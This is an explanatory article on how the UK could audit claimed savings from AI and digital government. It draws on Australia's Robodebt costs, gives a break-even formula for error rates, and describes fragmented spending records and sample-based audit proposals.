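The government abandoned the method in November 2019, after conceding that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. The government therefore gained nothing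 from the money it collected through these debts, and the compensation came to A$587 million. That total excludes the cost of running the scheme and repairing the damage, as well as the harm to some people that refunds could not undo.

Robodebt applied the same faulty rule to everyone, but current AI systems can make different mistakes in different cases. An auditor therefore has to test a sample of decisions as well as the rules behind them.

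A department can estimate how many extra errors would cancel a saving:

*break-even rate of extra errors = net saving per case ÷ cost of putting one wrong case right*

In the audited example, the benefits office saves a net £300,000 on 100,000 cases, or £3 a case. If a wrong decision costs £300 to investigate, correct and compensate, the saving disappears once the tool causes one extra wrong decision per 100 cases. If the tool only sorts the post, a mistake might cost £10 to correct, and the office could tolerate 30 extra mistakes per 100 cases before losing money. The follow-up should also last at least as long as people have to appeal, because successful appeals could still reduce the reported saving.

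### Why the UK can't audit the whole

To audit its overall saving, the government needs a record of what it has spent on digital transformation. Its finance systems still couldn't produce one in October 2026. Chi Onwurah's committee had asked for annual figures. According to UK Parliament, she objected that ministers wanted taxpayers to fund large investments in technology but could not show where the money was going.

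Government technology spending is scattered across organisations that record it in different ways. Emily Middleton, a senior DSIT official, described "serious fragmentation" in evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Joe Hill of Re:State, who used to work at the Treasury, told the same inquiry that officials have occasionally mapped the spending, but that the work takes too long to repeat every year. Estimates of the total also differ. The committee uses a figure of over £26 billion a year, while Computing's *Government's £23b tech spend a "black box" due to poor oversight* gives £23 billion. The £3 billion difference is almost half the yearly saving that GDS expects from AI in the civil service.

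The cost of one AI tool can be spread across several accounts. The licence may be part of a larger software contract, a managed service provider may build the connection to the old system, and the training may come out of the personnel budget. Unless somebody labels these costs when the department pays them, an auditor has to reconstruct them from invoices.

The government also lacks good data on the services that AI is supposed to make cheaper. Central government spent about £450 billion on day-to-day running costs in 2024–25. According to a summary by Beyond the Vote, the Public Accounts Committee found that departments have no duty or incentive to collect detailed costs for individual services. They also lack a single owner for each service who can see all of it.

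The government instead reports what it has done and how many people use its services. When an MP asked in March 2026 what had changed since the *State of digital government review*, DSIT minister Ian Murray mentioned the merger of central digital teams and the launch of the GOV.UK app and a digital card for veterans. He added that 13.2 million people had proved their identity through One Login, the government's single sign-on system, and promised regular updates on the digital roadmap, according to Parallel Parliament. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee thought the roadmap needed overall measures of whether it was working.

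The One Login figure is useful because a service can only produce savings if people use it. To estimate those savings, the government would need to know how many of those people would otherwise have proved their identity another way, what that would have cost, and what One Login costs to run. It wouldn't need a complete account of digital spending.

Auditors could also test part of the overall claim now. In 2007 the National Audit Office examined 25 projects from a list of reported savings. The Treasury already collects departments' reported efficiencies, including the £366 million for technology. Auditors could check the largest items and a random sample of the rest, reconstruct the costs of those projects alone, and publish the share of the savings they confirm. If departments labelled their AI projects in next year's returns, the auditors could give a separate figure for AI.
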